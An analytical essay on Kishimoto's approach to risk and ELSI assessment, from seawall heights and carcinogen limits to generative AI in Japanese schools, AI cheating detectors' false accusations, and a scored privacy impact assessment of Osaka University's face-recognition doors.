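The American physicist Alvin Weinberg introduced the term trans-science in 1972 for questions that can be asked of science but that science cannot answer. Some, such as what effects very low doses of radiation have, would take unlimited time and money to answer. Others depend on human behaviour, or concern which research a country should pursue. A scientist who does not know the answer can say so, but an official still has to decide. At a workshop in January 2020, Kishimoto urged officials to stop pretending that science had determined such decisions. He wanted them to explain the steps between the evidence and the decision, rather than stop at "we don't know" or "it's political".

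He gave the seawalls built after the 2011 tsunami as an example. The governor of Miyagi prefecture had said that their height had a proper scientific basis. Kishimoto traced how planners had set the height for one stretch of coast. They planned for the kind of tsunami that comes once every few decades to few centuries, not the largest kind, which comes once every few centuries to a thousand years. They used about three recorded wave heights and a simulation of one tsunami, allowed for water piling up against the wall, and arrived at 8.9 metres. They then added a metre for safety. The guidelines told them to consider the landscape, the environment, cost and public use before fixing the final height, but in practice they kept the 9.9 metres. The simulation was scientific, but the choice of tsunami and the extra metre were policy decisions.

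Limits on carcinogens involve similar choices. Since 1996, Japan has aimed for a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 from air pollutants that have no safe dose, and regulators later used the same figure for tap water. But they ban such substances when manufacturers deliberately add them to food, as with a colouring made from the madder plant. For aflatoxin M1, a mould toxin in milk, the Food Safety Commission estimated a lifetime risk of 4 in a million even for people near the top of the exposure range. It set no limit and recommended keeping contamination as low as reasonably achievable. Regulators treated these cases differently partly because of how the carcinogen got into the air, water or food, which toxicology does not cover.

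New technologies widen the gap, because society does not yet have rules or norms for using them. Kishimoto called this gap a policy vacuum in *Emerging technologies and the policy vacuum*. He wanted to fill it partly with "regulatory science", meaning research that answers policymakers' questions. His model for it was regulatory impact analysis, which he had recommended to ministries in 2004. In *The ELSI of EdTech as an Emerging Technology*, Kishimoto (2022) gave Japan's Covid contact-tracing app as an example of the vacuum, because there had been no proper discussion of how people should and should not use it.

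The pandemic also prompted Kishimoto's *Visualization and Bridging the Gap Between Science and Policy* (2021), which argued that decision-makers always consider economic effects and other risks, and should do so openly, through a procedure that makes each consideration visible. Few fields had an established method for this, and he wanted researchers to develop one in normal times, because governments cannot do something in an emergency if they cannot do it normally. In the same journal issue, *Scientific Advice and Public Communication* (Kano, Sumida and Sato, 2021) found that Japan's Covid experts had gone beyond their official role by recommending overall strategy and appealing to the public to change its behaviour. Without an agreed procedure, it is hard to tell which parts of such advice are science.

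### Separate ethical, legal and social verdicts

The term ELSI comes from the American Human Genome Project, which from 1990 spent 3 percent, and later at least 5 percent, of its outside research budget on ethical, legal and social questions. Kishimoto applies the term to all new technologies and treats its three parts separately. He uses "ethics" to mean the fairly stable norms that people ought to rely on, which form the basis of law and guide lawmakers when they revise it. He uses "society" to mean public opinion, which changes easily.

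In 2019 he described three ways the verdicts can differ. He did not match them to examples, so the pairings below are not his.

| Law | Ethics | Society | Possible case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Wrong | Rejects it | Insurers' use of genetic tests in the United States before 2008 |
| Lawful | Acceptable | Rejects it | Camera trial at Osaka Station, 2014 |
| Unlawful | Doubtful | Accepts it | Riding electric scooters without a licence in Japan before July 2023 |

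Before 2008, American federal law did not stop an insurer from refusing someone an individual health policy because of a genetic test result, although many state laws did. Kishimoto credits the genome project's ELSI programme with helping to bring about the federal law against genetic discrimination.

Kishimoto describes the Osaka case in an interview with Kiichiro Inui (2023). A project planned to install more than 90 cameras in the station building to record people's routes. The organisers announced that they would not identify anyone, and they expected no trouble. After press reports, people feared that the cameras would track them, and the organisers cancelled the trial. A review committee of outside lawyers and other experts found nothing illegal but said that the organisers had explained far too little. If the organisers' only failure was poor publicity, the trial belongs in the second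 row, but someone who thinks people have a right to know when a camera is following them would put it in the first.

In his 2023 slides, Kishimoto lists electric scooters among the technologies that create gaps between ethics, law and society. Japan required a driving licence to ride one on the road until July 2023, when a new law exempted riders aged 16 and over on slow scooters. The change shows that lawmakers accepted these scooters, though pedestrians may not have. When developers are confident that society will accept a technology, Kishimoto advises them to propose ethical principles for its use and seek a change in the law.

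Companies used to ask their lawyers what the courts would allow and their publicity department what the public would tolerate. Kishimoto now considers both unreliable, since the law lags behind technology and public opinion is hard to predict. He told Inui that ethics is stable enough to serve as a compass, even though it is not eternal truth. By 2025 he had extended the Guide 51 definition to cover ethics, so that developers should assess a technology before releasing it and show that it poses no ethically intolerable risk. But the Osaka trial shows that people who share a stable principle can still disagree about whether someone has broken it.

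### Who decides when people disagree

Kishimoto's interviewer at the University of Tokyo objected that consumers regard no risk as acceptable. Kishimoto agreed and said that acceptability varies between people, with circumstances and over time. He therefore did not think society should decide which risks are acceptable. He proposed presenting several scenarios, estimating the risks, costs and benefits of each, and having stakeholders discuss them until they reach a consensus. This fits with calling safety a social agreement if he meant that people should agree case by case rather than adopt one fixed limit. But he did not explain what should happen if they fail to agree.

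Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot accepts a small risk of fire in return for clean floors, and a neighbour in the same wooden apartment block gets only the risk. Comparing scenarios might help, for example by showing that a better sensor or an insurance policy would satisfy both. If the neighbour still refuses, requiring consensus would let him veto the robot, while letting the manufacturer or a majority decide would impose the risk on him.

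People may also disagree about whether the technology is worth having. *From objective to constituted risk* (2016) argues that European risk policy limits safety debates to a supposedly objective picture of risk and does not openly consider the goals of innovation. Kishimoto's procedure allows more discussion of those goals, because it begins with what people want to protect and includes the benefits. Whoever writes the scenarios still has considerable influence over the discussion, and Kishimoto wants developers to argue for their own products. In 2019 he expected critics to ask whether researchers who receive ELSI funding would be free to criticise the programme that pays them.

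Hideyuki Hirakawa (2021), in *Decision-Making and Communication in a Society Living with Covid*, proposed keeping the functions of science and politics separate while letting them interact. On that view politicians or officials make the final choice, and Kishimoto himself left the decision on a proposed rule to officials in 2004. But in a policy vacuum there may be no official responsible for deciding. Kishimoto also observed in 2020 that regulators can hardly act before an accident has happened, that nobody notices if they do prevent one, and that they avoid looking for new risks because critics might later accuse them of having known.

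The decision can then fall to a court. In 2018 the Hiroshima High Court considered whether the risk of a catastrophic volcanic eruption made the Ikata nuclear plant too dangerous. It relied on "social convention", reasoning that the state had no specific plans for such an eruption and that most people did not make an issue of it. Kishimoto asked whether, by this reasoning, the authorities would do better not to inform the public. The court had taken people's silence as acceptance of the risk, although many of them may never have heard of it.

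In *Science, Technology, Innovation and Society*, Tadashi Kobayashi (2024) still listed among the unanswered questions who should judge what may be done and how they should judge it. For a product like the cleaning robot, the manufacturer usually still decides, and its managers can avoid blame for a fire by never selling the robot.

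## Generative AI and personal data: what replaces the numbers

In his 2021 interview with the ELSI Center, Kishimoto said that he had also taken up subjects like privacy and human rights, which are harder to quantify than safety or health. He took this as a sign that people want to protect a wider range of things than before. Nobody has a dose-response function for a loss of privacy, so he had to find other ways to assess such harms. Much of his recent work concerns generative AI in schools, where teachers and pupils began using it before there were rules.

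### Pupils as users

Earlier school software mostly analysed pupils. *EdTech ELSI101* (2022), a booklet from Kei Kano's laboratory at Shiga University, lists programs that take attendance by face recognition and judge from faces and voices whether pupils are concentrating or confused. A wrong judgement could harm pupils who had never used the software themselves.

Kishimoto (2025), in *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, argued that generative AI turns pupils into active users, which widens both the risks and the benefits. A pupil can ask for an explanation at any hour, but can also copy a false answer or type in something private. He followed the technology from training data collection to output and identified bias, hallucination (false statements presented as fact), privacy violations and copyright infringement as the main concerns. He also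 thought schools would have to reconsider what teaching and learning are for.

He recommended that schools and public bodies influence AI companies through procurement guidelines and pledges, that institutions adopt their own policies, and that teachers and pupils learn how to use AI. A procurement rule is stronger than a pledge because a school can refuse to buy, but neither covers a free chatbot that a pupil uses at home. The education ministry's guidelines (MEXT, 2026, English version) deal with a similar range of problems, from bias and security to the meaning of learning.

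Consent is another difficulty. In its guidance on educational data, the ministry says schools should do more than obey the privacy law. Pupils should also understand and accept how a school uses their data, and should not be disadvantaged by it. In a talk in March 2025, Kishimoto asked whether minors can give such agreement, and how anyone would predict who will be disadvantaged.

### What has gone wrong

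Kaito Wakabayashi and Kishimoto (2025) gathered incidents up to July 2025 in *Collection of National and International Cases to Examine ELSI of Generative AI in Education*. At a private junior high school in Tokyo, more than half of about 250 first-year pupils gave the same wrong answer in a science assignment. In each class, 60 to 70 percent of pupils had searched the web and copied an answer generated by the search engine's AI. Their teacher thought the incident had taught them the value of looking things up themselves.

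The Los Angeles school district used a chatbot called Ed to answer parents' questions about attendance and marks. In 2024, a former engineer at the company that built Ed told the authorities that the chatbot's prompts contained pupils' personal data, including data irrelevant to the question. He said this broke the district's security policy.

Many of the cases concern accusations of cheating. In 2023, detection software wrongly flagged an essay by a final-year student at the University of California. She cleared herself with the document's editing history, but the investigation stayed on record and she had to explain it when applying to law schools. In another case, an autistic student received a mark of zero because a detector wrongly classified the student's formulaic writing as machine-generated. The mark was later corrected, but the student was warned that the university would treat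 another flag as plagiarism.

Wakabayashi and Kishimoto also cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which detectors flagged 5 percent of texts by native English speakers and 61 percent of texts by non-native speakers. Other researchers have since proposed a detector without this bias. Bias in marking is harder to attribute to AI. The Learning Agency, an American research organisation, found that GPT-4o gave lower marks to essays by Black pupils, but there was a similar gap in the marks humans had given the same set of essays.

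A collection of incidents shows who suffers from a mistake, though not how common such incidents are. Wakabayashi and Kishimoto considered it especially important to know who suffers, because a pupil has less power than a school or a company.

### Detectors, bans and countervailing risks

A detector is meant to reduce the risk of cheating, but it brings a countervailing risk of false accusations. The detectors Liang tested would have flagged about 61 of every 100 essays by honest non-native speakers. Before buying a detector, a school needs to know both how many cheats it catches and how many honest students it flags.

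A ban on AI can also create a trade-off. An experiment in Kishimoto's case collection illustrates this, though he does not use it for that purpose. Bastani and colleagues gave high-school pupils a tutor based on GPT-4. Pupils with unrestricted access did better than pupils without AI while they could use the tutor, but worse in an exam where nobody could use it. Pupils whose tutor gave hints instead of answers did about as well in the exam as those who had studied without AI.

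Suppose 100 pupils use a hint-giving tutor at school. The school bans AI, 40 pupils stop using AI, and 60 switch to an ordinary chatbot at home. Going by the experiment's results, the ban would lower the exam marks of the 60 and not change those of the 40. If all 100 had been using an ordinary chatbot before the ban, it would raise the marks of the 40 who stopped and not change the others' marks. Whether the ban helps therefore depends on what pupils used before and what they switch to. A full comparison would also have to include privacy and the cost of the tutor.

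Wakabayashi and Kishimoto wrote that nobody can stop AI from entering schools, and that some of its effects should be good. They hoped people would rediscover the parts of teaching that AI could replace but should not. Their forecast may be fair, but it does not settle whether a particular school should buy a particular product.

### The surveys of 2023

Kishimoto had begun by listing problems in *An Overview of the ELSI of Generative AI* (Amelia Katirai, Kazuki Ide and Kishimoto, 2023), a survey of research papers, news reports and company documents up to March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared. The three started from questions already asked about AI: whether developers had collected the training data properly, whether the algorithm was accurate and fair, and whether people used the output appropriately. They added a question specific to generative AI, about what it leaves out because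 nobody has digitised it. They grouped the issues under headings such as data, copyright, bias, privacy and security, misinformation and the environment.

The survey cites other researchers' estimate that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the view of Emily Bender and colleagues that environmental effects deserve the highest priority. It contains no ranking or measurements of its own, and there is no common scale for comparing carbon dioxide emissions with a biased sentence or a leaked address. Its authors warned that the situation might look quite different a week or a month later. A second survey by Kishimoto, Katirai and Ide (2023) covered April to August and focused on policy around the world.

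Such a list is useful for finding problems, but it is open to Ichimura's complaint that an analyst can make a list of risks as long as they like, because nothing removes risks that turn out to be negligible.

The first survey also mentions OpenAI's concern that powerful models might make long-term plans and seek power, and an open letter calling for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Kishimoto does not appear to have published a view of his own on catastrophic risk or loss of control from advanced AI.

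### Privacy impact assessment, step by step

To get from a list to a decision, Kishimoto turned to privacy impact assessment, a structured review of how a system could harm the people whose data it handles, done before the system is used. In *Risk Management for the Use of Personal Data (1)*, Kishimoto (2024) argued that the choices "safe or dangerous" and "legal or illegal" are no longer enough. New uses keep appearing, and Japan's privacy law forbids some that are improper but not plainly illegal. A 2002 law requires United States federal agencies to carry out such assessments, and in 2018 the European Union extended them to companies' risky uses of data. Some countries use a checklist of legal principles, some score risks, and some do both.

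*Risk Assessment of OUID (Osaka University IDentity) System* (Kishimoto, Tanaka and colleagues, 2024) applies the second approach to a face recognition system that opens doors at 27 places on Osaka University's campuses. The assessors began with a threshold analysis to decide whether the risk was large enough to justify a full assessment. They decided that it was, because the system was new to the university, used photographs of faces and was installed where many outsiders pass. They assessed only the system's use for opening doors, excluding possible later uses such as taking attendance, and left cybersecurity to a separate process.

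Next they described how the data would move, from the user uploading a photograph to the deletion of the camera's images after about two weeks. They listed everyone the system might affect, including children at the campus nursery, contractors, hospital patients and neighbours, and asked what each group would want to protect. The possible answers included health and property, but also dignity, freedom, time and friendships.

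The participants, who came from fields including ethics, sociology, economics and pharmacy, then listed 57 risks and merged them into 13. Twenty-one of the 57 went into a single item, misunderstanding and anxiety caused by poor explanation, such as the fear that the university was watching people. The 13 also included wrongly refusing someone entry, impersonation, and consent given under pressure from colleagues.

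They scored each risk from 1 to 4 for impact and from 1 to 4 for likelihood, and multiplied the two. A score of 8 or more meant that the university had to act, 3 to 6 that it should do what it could, and 1 or 2 that it could leave the risk alone. For privacy and human rights they fixed these levels in advance:

| Score | Impact: mental suffering | Likelihood: share of people affected |
|---|---|---|
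| 4 | Damage that cannot be undone | 50 percent or more |
| 3 | Damage that needs treatment | 10 percent or more |
| 2 | Temporary damage | 1 percent or more |
| 1 | Slight discomfort | Under 1 percent |

Before any measures, four risks required action, eight were in the middle category and one could be left alone. The assessors proposed twelve measures, among them briefings, shorter storage of entry logs, and a ban on making sign-up rates a performance target for departments. Anyone could also keep using a key card. When the assessors scored the risks again as if the university had adopted every measure, none scored 8 or above. They concluded that the system posed broadly no unacceptable risk, but that it was essential to assess it again after its introduction, because they could score only the risks they had been able to imagine.

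Kishimoto has also helped to apply the idea outside the university. He sat on the expert panel of the organisers of the Osaka world exposition, who used a version called VPIA for visitors' data. He described VPIA in a December 2025 note (Kishimoto, 2025).

### Comparison with the chemical method

| Stage | Toluene | AI and personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Tons released by factories, vehicles and products | Has a counterpart: the path of the data from collection to deletion, or from training to output |
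| Exposure | Concentration people breathe over a year | Partial counterpart: who is affected, and roughly what share of them |
| Dose-response | Curves fitted to printing workers' symptoms | No counterpart: a group judges how severe the harm would be |
| Common unit | QALYs | Partial counterpart: a score from 1 to 16 |
| Cost per unit of benefit | Yen per QALY gained | No counterpart: assessors consider cost but do not divide it by the benefit |

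Kishimoto and colleagues say the difference arises because face recognition affects more kinds of people in more kinds of ways than a chemical does, and because privacy and human rights are hard to quantify. By their account, engineers can measure how often a camera mistakes one person for another, but there is no objectively correct figure for how users will feel about it.

The score is not a common unit of risk, because the steps between the levels are not equal in size. Scores can't be added up, and a score of 8 does not mean twice the risk of a score of 4. On the levels above, irreversible damage to just under 1 percent of users scores 4 (4 × 1), and so does slight discomfort in half of them (1 × 4). With 1,000 users, nine people harmed for life would count the same as 500 who feel mildly uneasy.

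The assessors also scored the worst case they could reasonably expect. Kishimoto had accepted this kind of caution for screening chemicals but not for comparing them. By that standard, the university can use the face recognition scores to see which problems need attention, but not to judge whether a longer briefing would do more good than a better camera. He has kept the screening part of the chemical method but lost the method of comparison he designed to improve on it.

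Some of the gaps come from missing research rather than from the nature of the harm. A school could use the number of honest essays and a detector's error rate to estimate how many pupils would face false accusations, much as Kishimoto estimated how many people had symptoms from toluene. Bastani's experiment compared different kinds of access to AI. Comparing different amounts as well would give something close to a dose-response function for exam results. People would still have to judge how bad a false accusation is compared with a lower mark, but QALYs also rest on people's judgements about health, which researchers collect with surveys.

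### Ethics review in universities and companies

A privacy impact assessment deals with one system at a time, usually on request. Kishimoto also wanted a regular procedure. In a December 2023 talk, *Placing Research Ethics Review at the Core of RRI*, he proposed building on the committees that already review medical research. RRI stands for responsible research and innovation, a European idea that researchers should anticipate consequences, reflect on their assumptions, include other people and respond to what they learn. He thought RRI had remained too abstract outside medicine, and that ethics review was concrete but researchers saw it as an unavoidable nuisance.

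He proposed extending review from medicine to other fields, companies and local governments. Review would also cover a technology's whole life, from basic research to long-term effects, rather than only the start of a study. Medicine already has something like this, with trials, approval and monitoring after sale. The committees could borrow methods such as citizens' juries and foresight exercises. He also wanted them to recognise that the person at risk is now often someone whose phone or bank card supplies the data and who never meets the researchers, rather than a volunteer in a laboratory.

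Several technology companies had asked his centre to help them set up internal reviews. Mercari, which runs an online marketplace, announced ethics measures for its research division in 2021, and the internet company CyberAgent set up a committee with outside experts in 2022. Kishimoto's 2023 slides list other ways to bring ethics into a company: a chief ethics officer, an existing department such as legal affairs, or training for all staff. An outside committee is more independent than a department, but it still reviews only what the company chooses to submit.

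Kishimoto acknowledged that the humanities and social sciences had no common guidelines and few specialists, so standards differed between universities and even between departments. A researcher could look for a lenient committee. Interview studies often change as they go along, so approval in advance doesn't suit them well, and experiments in behavioural economics may not work if participants know what they are agreeing to.

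There is a larger gap in schools. In slides from March 2025, Kishimoto pointed out that ethics review does not cover teaching or administration. His centre learned of the university's face recognition project only from a press release in December 2023. Likewise, a school may be able to adopt a chatbot for lessons without the committee approval that a researcher might need to test it on pupils. Kishimoto thought local governments, which run most of Japan's public schools, had no safeguard.

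### Contracts with companies

In 2019, Kishimoto expected critics to raise three concerns about ELSI work: that it might involve conflicts of interest, that it might have no noticeable effect however much money it received, and that nobody might know how to measure its success. He was talking about a government research programme, but the same questions apply to his centre, which had carried out ten projects with nine companies by March 2025.

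There is a real conflict of interest. Joint research with the advertising company Dentsu began in September 2019, before the centre opened. Kishimoto, Yusuke Nagato and Heechul Ju presented results of this collaboration in a 2022 paper. Ju works for Dentsu and is also a visiting associate professor at the centre, according to his 2024 slides. Mercari and the university agreed to open a joint laboratory there in July 2025.

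The face recognition assessment is a harder test. The electronics company NEC supplied the system, had developed the assessment method with the centre, and employed one of the eight authors, who was on secondment. The authors disclosed this and added that he had no direct connection with the department supplying the university. Among the faults they found was the university's failure to consult people beforehand. But although their method begins by asking whether face recognition is needed at all, the 13 risks they scored did not include the possibility that it was unnecessary. The published report also has no comments from outside reviewers, unlike the chemical assessments from Nakanishi's centre.

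There is more evidence of the centre's activity than of its effect on how well passengers or students are protected. Under its contract with Dentsu, the centre reviewed an industry body's guidelines on location data and worked on ethical guidelines, a privacy policy and staff training for the Osaka Metro group (Osaka University ELSI Center, 2024). The Osaka University ELSI Center's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) records that, after the face recognition assessment, the centre's researchers began meeting the university's digital office every two weeks. The meetings give them a chance to raise problems earlier than a press release did.

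The drop in risk scores is the closest thing to evidence of success, but it is the assessors' own prediction of what their proposed measures would achieve. A better test would compare the scores with how many people were later refused entry at the doors, how many complained, and how many felt pressured to sign up. The centre could also publish how many company projects its advice had changed or stopped.
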